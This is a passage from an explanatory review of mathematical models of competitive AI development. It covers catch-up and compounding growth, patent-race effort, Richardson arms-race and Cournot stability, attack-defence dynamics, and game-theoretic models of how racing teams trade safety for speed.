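Followers also learn from leaders, by hiring their staff, reading their papers or training on the outputs of their models. A simple way to include this is to let the follower close the gap at a rate c:

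dB/dt = kB^p + c(A − B)

At p = 1, the follower catches up in relative terms for any positive c. The gap as a share of the leader's capability shrinks at the rate c, so with c = 0.5 per year it falls to about an eighth of its original size in just over four years. The absolute gap still grows if c is below k.

At p = 2, the proportional rate of change of the ratio is

(A − B)(k − c/B)

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls only while the follower's capability is below c/k. Above that level, the leader's extra growth from compounding exceeds what the follower gains by copying. With k = 1, c = 3 and the same starting capabilities as before, the ratio falls from 1.10 to about 1.04 at t = 0.59, when the follower's capability passes 3. By t = 0.9 it has risen to 1.56, compared with 11 without copying.

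The time lag shrinks throughout, from 0.091 at the start to 0.014 when the ratio is smallest and 0.005 at t = 0.9. The follower always grows faster than the leader did at the same capability, because it can copy the leader. The ratio still widens after that minimum, because growth is now so fast that capability increases by a large factor even during a tiny lag.

The threshold is also c/k in the stepwise model, for any step length. But if the follower copies more than the whole gap in one step, it will overshoot the leader, just as the developer with the long decision period overshot its spending target.

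The assumption that c stays constant is less secure. If the follower's own AI systems do the copying, c might rise in proportion to B. The threshold would then disappear, and the follower would gain either at every level of capability or at none, depending on whether copying or compounding has the larger constant.

### Staggered releases

Outsiders mostly see the models that developers release, and releases come in steps even if the underlying capability grows smoothly. Suppose two developers have equal capability, which doubles every six months. Each releases a model every six months, but their schedules are three months apart.

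| Month | Developer releasing | Capability of its new model | Capability of rival's latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Y | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 6 | X | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 9 | Y | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 12 | X | 4.00 | 2.83 |

The two developers take turns leading by 41 per cent, although their underlying positions are always level. A change of leader therefore need not mean that one has gained on the other in underlying position.

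If Y is two months behind but releases each model three months after X's latest, it still takes the lead with every release and holds it half the time. The lag affects only the margins, with Y leading by 12 per cent after its own releases and X by 78 per cent after its own. If Y were more than three months behind, it would never lead. On this schedule, regular changes of leader show that the lag is under three months, but not which developer is behind.

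Faster growth (p above 1) would widen the margins but not change the order of the releases, which depends only on the lag and the schedule.

### Whether leaders or laggards try harder

In the models so far, developers put in the same effort whatever their position. In economists' models of research and development (R&D) races, firms choose their effort, and their position affects that choice.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) describes a tug-of-war between two firms seeking a patent. Each discovery moves the race one step along a line towards the end belonging to the firm that made it, and a firm wins when the race reaches its end. Position is discrete, but time is continuous. Each firm chooses an effort rate and waits a random time for its next discovery. If the rates are x and y, the firm with rate x wins the step with probability x/(x + y), and the step takes 1/(x +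 y) units of time on average.

Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

*On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) gives Harris and Vickers' solution for firms whose spending rate is the square of their effort. The table uses Hammond's formulas, with the leader's highest effort set at 100.

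| Leader's distance past the midpoint (steps) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader wins the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 71 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 71 | 25 | 74% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 4.4 | 85% |
| 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 92% |

Both firms reduce their effort as the gap widens, but the follower does so much faster. The race also slows, with the average step taking about 35 times as long in the bottom row as in the top row. An analyst who counted rounds instead of months would miss this slowdown.

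*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds similar discouragement in a tug-of-war fought in rounds. Each win makes the winner relatively stronger in the next round, and a rival that falls far enough behind gives up before the contest ends. The rivals' total spending therefore stays below the value of the prize, however long the contest is.

A small difference in motivation can discourage a firm even when it is level with its rival. Hammond studied a tug-of-war played in rounds on an endless line, looking for Nash equilibria in which spending depends only on the current position. His numerical work indicates that these exist only if the two prizes differ by no more than about one part in 10,000. In *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, Hammond (2025) then takes a continuous-time limit, in which each step becomes very small and mostly random, and finds that such equilibria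 exist only if the prizes are exactly equal. His intuition is that a player with slightly more to gain can always outspend the other a little, so the other gives up and the first wins while spending almost nothing. Only the version in rounds allows unequal prizes, but the difference it allows is so small that it would hardly matter to real firms.

These results depend on a single prize at the end. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) instead lets firms earn profits throughout. In its continuous-time model, effort and chance together move the state of competition, which tends towards wherever the firms' joint payoff is greater. Suppose two equal firms earn 4 each, while a clear leader earns 10 and its follower 1. Moving from a tie to a clear lead gains the leader 6, while restoring the tie gains the follower only 3, so the leader has more reason to work. If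 a clear leader earned only 6, pulling away would gain it 2, and the follower would have more reason to work.

Which firm tries harder depends on the payoffs and on which equilibrium the firms are in, not just on whether time is continuous. Because effort is costly, firms may drift towards positions where they can both relax, and the pattern of effort and the movement of the market can reinforce each other. In their simulations, Budd and colleagues found that there may be equilibria in which the laggard works harder even though every other influence favours the leader.

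A follower may also be able to jump ahead. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower stays in a race only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, even if it is already almost as likely to win as the leader. Whether it can jump ahead depends on the research technology and on what the firms know about each other's progress.

### Whether one developer takes everything

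Ord argues that AI systems building better AI systems would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does not model two developers, but if the rival stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would widen because the leader would gain more capability in those months as growth sped up.

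Suppose that a developer's capability doubles every six months until AI automates its research, and every 0.6 months after that. A leader three months ahead is at first 1.41 times as capable as the follower. Once the leader automates its research, its capability doubles five times in the three months before the follower does the same. By then the leader is 32 times as capable.

Once both developers are growing exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays at 32 until the leader reaches the ceiling on capability that Ord expects. If that ceiling is about 1,000 times the level at which automation began, the leader reaches it six months after automating. The follower reaches it three months later, and the ratio returns to 1.

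In this example the leader is 32 times as capable for three months. Whether it wins the race outright depends on whether it can do something permanent in that time, such as buying up the supply of chips or disabling its rival's data centres, which the growth equations don't model. The ceiling on capability may also differ between developers. Ord notes that growth might stall because of limitations in the AI system that started it, in which case a follower with a better starting design could finish ahead.

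If discouraged followers give up, as Harris and Vickers' model suggests, a leader in AI would have less opposition as well as more capable systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader may stop once it is far enough above the safety threshold and wait for either safety or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps going partly because development has no direct cost in this model, so giving up would save it nothing. Real training runs are expensive, so a real follower is less likely to do this.

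Their model also has no compounding, so two racing firms stay the same distance apart. But under any growth law, a leader that pauses loses one month of its lead every month. A leader three months ahead would lose its whole lead in three months, even if it had been 32 times as capable as its rival when it stopped.

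## Models in which rivals react to each other's spending

In the patent races above, a firm's effort depends on its position. The best-known model of an arms race leaves position out and lets each side respond to the other's spending. Richardson began writing equations about the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, and they reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. For two developers who invest x and y, the equations are

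dx/dt = by − ax + q

dy/dt = bx − ay + q

Here b measures how strongly a developer reacts to its rival's investment, a measures how much the cost of its own investment restrains it, and q is a constant push. In the military version, a positive q represents ill will that would persist even if both sides stopped spending, and a negative q represents good will (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025, *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*). For an AI developer, q could stand for customer demand, which would justify some investment even without a rival. Real policies sometimes resemble this kind of reaction rule. Smith gives the example of Britain before 1914, which aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

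At the rest point the two developers spend the same amount, so bx − ax + q = 0 and each spends q/(a − b). To find out whether spending returns there, we take the sum and the difference of the two equations. The difference x − y always shrinks to zero, at the rate a + b. The total x + y approaches its rest value at the rate a − b, so it returns only if b is less than a, meaning that a developer feels the cost of its own spending more strongly than the threat from its rival's.

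If b is above a, spending grows exponentially at the rate b − a, with no finite-time singularity. Richardson thought that such growth could lead to war, though Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. With good will, represented by a negative q, the outcome depends on initial spending. For example, when a = 1, b = 1.5 and q = −1, there is an unstable rest point where each side spends 2. If their combined spending starts above 4, they escalate without limit, and if it starts below 4, they disarm completely.

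If the developers differ, with restraints a₁ and a₂ and reactions b₁ and b₂, the condition becomes a₁a₂ > b₁b₂. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, by Faria and Martynyuk, gives an example in which one side has a reaction of 3 and a restraint of 2, while the other has a reaction of 0.25 and a restraint of 1. The product of the restraints is 2 and that of the reactions is 0.75, so the second side's weak reaction offsets the first side's strong one, and without a delay the race settles.

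### The same race with a decision period

Now suppose that both developers revise their plans at the same moments and keep to them for a period h. Each one's investment changes by h(by − ax + q) before the next decision. Over one period, the gap in the total is multiplied by 1 − h(a − b) and the difference between the two by 1 − h(a + b). The race is therefore stable if b is below a, as before, and if in addition

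h(a + b) < 2

With a = 1 and b = 0.5 per year, the limit on h, the time between decisions, is 4/3 years. A single developer with the same a could wait up to 2 years. The rival's reaction lowers the limit because each side corrects for the other's position as well as its own.

The table shows a case just beyond the limit, with h = 1.5 and q = 1. At the rest point, each developer spends 2. One developer starts at 1 and the other at 3.

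| Decision | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 0.44 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.95 | 4.00 |

Figures for the whole industry would not show these swings. At the next decision the equations make y negative, but spending cannot be negative. If we set a floor at zero, the swings stop growing and approach a cycle in which each developer alternates between 0 and 6, with one at 0 when the other is at 6. Each then spends 3 on average, 50% more than at the rest point.

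Spending can run away through escalation or overshooting, and only overshooting depends on the treatment of time. When b is above a, the total's gap is multiplied by 1 + h(b − a), which exceeds one for every h, so strong reaction produces escalation in both versions of the model. Overshooting occurs only when the decision period h is long enough. In principle, the two also look different in data, since escalation raises both developers' spending together and overshooting makes them alternate.

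The second condition also depends on both rivals deciding at once. If they take turns, and each completes its move before the other decides, the condition loosens to ha < 2. The limit in the example then rises back to 2 years, the same as without a rival.

### Stable at a high level

Developers can spend very different amounts in stable races. With a = q = 1, each developer invests 2 when b = 0.5, 10 when b = 0.9 and 100 when b = 0.99. All three races are stable in continuous time, but if hazard rose in proportion to total spending, the second would be five times as dangerous as the first. For military races, Smith similarly distinguishes a stable solution to the equations from strategic stability.

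When b is close to a, spending also responds strongly to changes in q and recovers slowly from disturbances. If q rises by 0.1, spending per developer rises by 0.2 when b = 0.5 and by 1 when b = 0.9. After a disturbance that raises both developers' spending, the gap takes 1.4 years to halve in the first case and 6.9 years in the second. The longest safe decision period falls only from 1.33 to 1.05 years, so a modeller who checked only for overshooting would see little difference between the two races.

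### More than two rivals

If each of n developers reacts with strength b to every other one, the condition for stability becomes (n − 1)b < a. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, spending settles down between any two developers but escalates among three, because each then responds to two rivals and (n − 1)b rises to 1.2, which is greater than a. Smith notes that three countries can likewise be unstable together even when every pair is stable. Whether time is discrete or continuous doesn't matter in this case, because the escalation comes from strong reactions.

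The economist Theocharis found in 1960 a different result, that the number of rivals matters only when they move in steps. His model builds on Cournot's nineteenth-century description of firms choosing how much to produce for a shared market. Each firm's best reply is the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others produce. A rival's output lowers the price and so discourages a firm from producing, whereas in Richardson's equations a rival's spending provokes more spending.

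We can read the quantities as developers' investments in capacity for a market they share. Suppose that each developer earns x(60 − total), where x is its own investment. Its best reply is then

x = (60 − the rivals' combined investment)/2

Each extra unit a rival spends lowers a developer's best reply by half a unit. With n developers, each spends 60/(n + 1) at the rest point, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Theocharis asked what happens if, in every round, each developer chooses the best reply to the others' spending in the previous round. In the table, each developer starts 2 units above the rest point.

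| Round | Two developers (rest point 20) | Three (rest point 15) | Four (rest point 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| 1 | 19 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 17 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 19.75 | 13 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 17 | 22.1 |

Investment converges to the rest point with two developers, repeats the same swing forever with three and diverges with four, as Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) report from Theocharis's paper. This happens because each developer corrects for the combined excess of all its rivals. If four developers each invest 2 units above the rest point, each faces a combined excess of 6 from its rivals and cuts its own investment to 3 units below the rest point. In general, when n developers share the same gap from the rest point, that gap is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 every round.

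According to Puu (2008), the economist Palander had presented much of this argument at a conference in 1936. Puu adds that both men considered only small disturbances, and that straight-line replies need a floor to keep quantities from becoming negative. With a floor at zero, the four developers' investments eventually stop diverging and alternate between 30 each in one round and nothing in the next.

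This problem does not arise in continuous time. Suppose that each developer moves its investment towards its current best reply at a speed of s times the remaining distance. The gap between total investment and its equilibrium then shrinks at the rate s(n + 1)/2, and differences between developers shrink at the rate s/2. Both rates are positive for any number of rivals, so investment always converges, and the total converges faster when there are more rivals. All developers still cut back together, but each sees the others' cuts as they happen and stops before cutting too far, whereas in rounds it sees them only once they are complete.

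### Replies to Theocharis

One counterargument is that firms seldom move all the way to their best reply in one round. If each developer covers only a fraction f of the distance, each round multiplies the shared gap by 1 − f(n + 1)/2, and investment converges when f is below 4/(n + 1). With four developers, f must be below 80 per cent, and with nine, below 40 per cent. A fixed fraction raises the number of developers at which investment stops converging, but there is still a limit. If every developer goes half way, the cycle returns with seven developers and investment diverges with eight or more.

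*Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) adds partial adjustment to a continuous-time Cournot model, in which each player mixes a past production level with its best reply to the production it expects from the others. Players may form these expectations in many ways, as long as no player expects a rival to be further from equilibrium than that rival has been before.

Rising costs have a similar effect. If a developer's marginal cost rises by 2d for every unit it adds, its best reply falls by only 1/(2 + 2d) per unit of rival investment. With n developers, simultaneous replies converge when d is above (n − 3)/2, the condition that *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (2015) gives for Fisher's generalisation of the model. With four developers, d must be above 0.5. This could matter in AI because a developer that expands quickly may have to pay more for scarce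 chips and electricity.

If developers take turns, the threshold disappears, so the instability requires simultaneous moves as well as discrete ones. Suppose four developers start at 14 and revise their investments one after another, each seeing the others' latest choices. After two rounds they are at 11.2, 11.3, 12.0 and 12.7, close to the rest point of 12. Investments converge for any number of rivals because every best reply raises the same function of all the investments, and that function has a single peak at the rest point.

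Firms may also follow different rules from one another. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) shows that adding competitors may then make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) models markets in which some firms respond to the previous round while others play the Nash equilibrium or predict correctly, and it reproduces Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case.

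### Late reactions in continuous time

A continuous model can overshoot too if its parties act on old information. In a version of Richardson's equations that Hill introduced, both terms refer to the situation a fixed lag L ago:

dx/dt = by(t − L) − ax(t − L) + q

Faria and Martynyuk derive the exact lag at which the rest point loses its stability. For two identical developers their formula reduces to

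L < π/(2(a + b))

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the limit on the lag is 1.05 years, compared with 1.33 years for the decision period. Both limits depend on a + b because in both cases the difference between the developers' spending overshoots. At the critical lag, spending swings with a period of four times the lag, about 4.2 years, and one developer's spending peaks when the other's is lowest. Hill's published condition put the limit three times as high, so it would wrongly classify this race as stable with a lag of three years. Faria and Martynyuk attribute the discrepancy to a minor mistake.

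Once the lag exceeds the critical value, the swings in the linear equations grow without limit, and a longer lag never restores stability. In a nonlinear model, Faria and Martynyuk expect a lasting cycle of bounded size if hostility levels off as arsenals grow. If hostility instead rises at an increasing rate, the cycles near the threshold are unstable, and a small shock can start an escalation that does not stop.

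They conclude that slow reactions can make peace impossible even when both sides want it. That depends on an assumption about what arrives late. In Hill's version, a developer responds late to its own spending as well as to its rival's. If it knows its own spending at once and only the news about its rival is late, the equation is

dx/dt = by(t − L) − ax + q

When b is below a, this race is stable for every lag, because a disturbance can persist only if the delayed reaction is at least as strong as the immediate restraint. For the same reason, observing the rival only once every h years does not destabilise the race. Faria and Martynyuk interpret the lag as time for intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction. Slow intelligence delays only information about the rival, while slow construction also delays a party's control over its own arsenal. For AI developers, commitments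 to data centres that take years to build are therefore a likelier source of this instability than secrecy.

The strengths of restraint and reaction may also vary over time. Without a lag, Martynyuk and colleagues prove stability for two identical rivals if b always stays below half of a by some margin. Faria and Martynyuk require only that b stay below a by some margin. With a lag, one of their conditions for identical rivals is that L(a + b) + b/a stay below 1. In the running example, this guarantees stability for lags under four months, which is about a third of the exact limit when the strengths are constant.

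### Attack and defence with AI

Richardson's b is a constant, so a party reacts in the same way at every level of spending. In Bono's model of cybersecurity investment, the attacker's reaction varies in strength and can change sign. The odds of a breach equal the original odds, multiplied by the attacker's amplification and divided by 1 plus the effective defence. With an original chance of 10 per cent, an attacker's AI that doubles the odds and an effective defence of 3, the chance of a breach is about 5 per cent. If the attacker's AI also halves the effective defence, the chance rises to about 8 per cent.

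This second channel gives the attacker more to gain when there is more defence to wear away. As the defender invests more, the attacker's best reply therefore rises at first, then falls because strong defences make attacks unprofitable. The defender's best reply always rises with the attacker's investment. Bono proves that at most one equilibrium has both sides investing if defences do not erode too quickly. With exponential erosion there can be several such equilibria, and his result that the race converges from any starting point no longer applies.

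Bono limits the discrete-time result to steps small enough to prevent overshooting. A calculation near the rest point indicates how small they must be. Suppose the defender adds 2 units for each extra unit of attack, while the attacker cuts 1.5 units for each extra unit of defence. The two investments then circle the rest point. If both sides adjust at the same time, they settle only if each covers less than half the distance to its best reply in each step. In continuous time, they settle however large these responses are.

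That guarantee holds only for two players. When both continuously adjust their investments towards their best replies, any area in the plane of the two investments steadily shrinks, which rules out a closed loop. With three or more players, the same shrinkage can occur alongside a permanent cycle, so a race between one attacker and several defenders might never settle, even in continuous time.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a race that has a rest point but almost never reaches it. Let A be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention, such as credentials revoked and dangerous tools removed. With their illustrative numbers, the equations are

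dA/dt = A(0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

dP/dt = 0.3 − 0.5A

Prevention slows the growth of the attacker's capability because it leaves fewer targets. Capability erodes prevention by opening new routes of attack. The rest point is at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61, where the eigenvalues are 0.173 and −0.173. One eigenvalue is positive, so the rest point is unstable and almost every disturbance eventually grows.

The exceptions form the boundary between containment and runaway. Near the rest point, staying on this boundary requires about 0.29 more prevention for each additional 0.1 of attacker capability. Above the boundary, prevention accumulates, capability decays and the hazard falls towards zero. Below it, prevention runs out in finite time. Capability then grows exponentially, without a singularity, at 40 per cent a year if the unit of time is a year.

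This boundary also exists in discrete time. With a decision period h, each step multiplies the two components of a disturbance by 1 + 0.173h and 1 − 0.173h, so one grows and the other shrinks unless h exceeds about 11.5. Far from the rest point, a longer period may shift the boundary and so change the outcome of a race that starts near it.

Nagaraj and Lee trace the approach to Intriligator and Brito, who asked in 1984 when an arms build-up crosses a threshold instead of returning to a stable equilibrium. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the threshold is a ratio of two rates rather than a balance of armaments. According to Smith, Brito and Intriligator argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition to a force is worth more than the last. Several equilibria may then exist, and arms control could move the parties from a high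 one to a low one.

### Rivals who never look ahead

The standing objection to these models is that their actors follow fixed rules. In Theocharis's three-firm cycle, each developer expects its rivals to repeat their last choice, but they change it every round. A developer that noticed the pattern could profit from it. For example, when its two rivals are about to invest 13 each, a developer following the rule also invests 13 and earns 273, but it would earn 289 by investing 17.

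Its foresight would also end the cycle. Each of the two remaining developers would face one rival at 13 and another at 17, and its best reply would be 15, which is the rest point. If a single developer predicts the others correctly, a permanent cycle appears at seven rivals instead of three. Puu (2006), in *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem*, doubts that foresight can fix the model in general. He argues that firms with these demand and cost conditions cannot all correctly foresee the results of their own and each other's actions.

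Fixed rules may still describe some organisations well. Smith points out that the actions in Richardson's equations could come from rational calculation or from bureaucratic rules of thumb. Smith also notes that Intriligator derived equations of this type in 1975 from optimal strategies in a nuclear war. Senghaas, a more radical critic, rejected the idea that arms races consist of reactions to a rival and attributed them to each country's own armaments policy. In the equations, b would then be near zero and q would be large. Tests of arms-race equations against spending data are relevant to this dispute.

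A fixed reaction rule leaves out what parties would do if they anticipated each other's reactions. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, and one developer permanently increases its own push q by 1. If it assumes that its rival's spending won't change, it expects to spend 1 more and to lead by 1. But the rival responds, the first developer responds to that, and so on, until the first developer is spending 1.33 more for a lead of only 0.67. A developer that foresaw this would have less reason to increase q, unless it expected its rival to give up.

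## Race games played once or in rounds

In a race game, each developer chooses what serves it best, given what it expects its rivals to choose. In the simplest version, each developer chooses only once, so the model doesn't need to include time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built such a game in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later work on AI races often starts from it.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and it picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the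 enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety level do.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra disaster risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

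safety level = µ / (n × enmity)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams are completely safe, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, again with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
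|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity, the number of teams and, more surprisingly, information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks it would avoid if it knew nothing and had to plan for its average prospects. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but if the second team is just behind, the leader has to reduce its own precautions until the second team no longer gains by taking even fewer.

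The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, but the other effects have exceptions. With µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

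Armstrong and colleagues solve directly for the Nash equilibrium, but they suggest that teams might reach it in practice by each reducing safety a little, then a little more in response to the others. In the example with five teams and an enmity of 1, a team that makes a small cut from complete safety gains 0.5 per unit and loses 0.2. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because the winner's AI is less likely to work and winning is therefore worth less. At a safety level of 0.4 the gain is also 0.2, so the teams stop cutting.

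### Market structure

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

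The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Firms still race when there are more of them than this, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is then negative. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up.

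Giving every firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the same critical number of firms. According to the University of Chicago, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can invest in both precautions and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market.

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy a risky system. A first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, especially if the firms' technologies are closely correlated. But a firm may hold back to learn from its rival's experiments at no cost to itself, and then too few firms enter.

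### What a single choice leaves out

A team that chooses once cannot observe its rivals and respond to them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point in *Racing to Ruin* about the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which leaves out observation and coordination over time. Such a team also cannot wait until it understands its technology better, or change its behavior when it falls behind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, but this requires the firms to move in sequence, so that the rivals learn of the commitment before they choose.

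Adding rounds does not necessarily make a race more cooperative. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, starts with a game played once between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most growth but both sides choose sabotage. Repeated play, decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike each make the rivalry worse.

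*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period it can hold back, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. At level 3, a state can deploy without any risk. Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria and, where there are several, study the safest.

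In this model, making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead at level 2. If the powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20 per cent each time it is deployed, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Lowering the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 per cent therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, because the states cannot become any more reckless.

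The danger also depends on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not deploy unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. A capable and very hostile laggard risks deploying while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. In Harris and Vickers' patent race, by contrast, a follower that fell behind could only try less hard, because it had no shortcut.

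### A race in rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race that takes W rounds of safe development to finish. In each round a team plays either Safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). A team that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. The teams share a market benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A team that is always unsafe has probability p_r of losing everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half of the time runs half that risk. In a later version, the race continues after each round with some probability, and W is the average number of rounds. If that probability is 99 per cent, W is 100.

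Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports on a version of this race with human players.

In this model, a race is short if the prize per round, B/W (the prize B divided by the number of rounds W), is much larger than the market benefit b. In the standard case the prize is 10,000 and b is 4, so a race of 100 rounds is short and a race of a million rounds is long. Whether a race is short therefore depends on the size of the prize relative to the market benefit as much as on the number of rounds.

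In a short race we can ignore b and c. We average payoffs over rounds and measure them in units of B/2W, which is what each of two safe teams earns.

- A safe team earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one.
- An unsafe team earns 2s(1 − p_r) against a safe rival and s(1 − p_r) against an unsafe one.

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe teams if 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which means

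p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out which conduct spreads, Han and colleagues ask which strategy earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. (Game theorists call that strategy risk-dominant.) Safe wins this comparison if 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe conduct makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these two values, unsafe conduct spreads even though all teams would be better off if everyone were safe.

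| p_r | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe spreads, and all earn more than if all were safe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Unsafe spreads, and all earn less |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Each strategy is the best reply to itself; unsafe has the advantage |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Each strategy is the best reply to itself; safe has the advantage |

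The table shows two different problems in the range between the thresholds. At p_r = 0.5, a team gains from being unsafe whatever its rival does. At p_r = 0.7, a team with a safe rival earns 1 by being safe and 0.9 by being unsafe, so teams would stay safe if each could count on the others to do the same. The first problem gives way to the second at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here. A regulator has to alter the payoffs below that level, but a credible assurance that the others are safe might be enough above it.

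The conditional strategy does not help in a short race. A developer using it responds to an unsafe rival by acting unsafely too, but by then it is already behind, and the rival wins the prize. In most repeated games, the threat of retaliation supports cooperation because a player who cheats can lose the benefits of cooperation in many future rounds, but in a short race nearly all of the payoff depends on finishing first.

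More teams make the problem worse, as in the single-choice models, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones. With N teams, the lower threshold stays the same, and the 3 in the upper one becomes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). At s = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.94.

These thresholds depend on an assumption about the value of time. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds a team actually plays, so a prize won in two-thirds of the time counts as one and a half times as large. That makes sense if a team can enter another equally valuable race straight away, but AI supremacy may be a prize that somebody wins only once. If teams instead discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and unsafe development shortens the race from three years to two, the prize is worth only about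 5 per cent more. The thresholds then fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.05 and 0.68, which eliminates nearly all the cases in which unsafe development was better for everyone.

### Long races, monitoring and networks

In a long race, the prize for finishing first hardly matters, and teams compete for the market in each round. Speed then matters less than the probability that an unsafe team gets caught. A team that gets caught earns nothing that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market.

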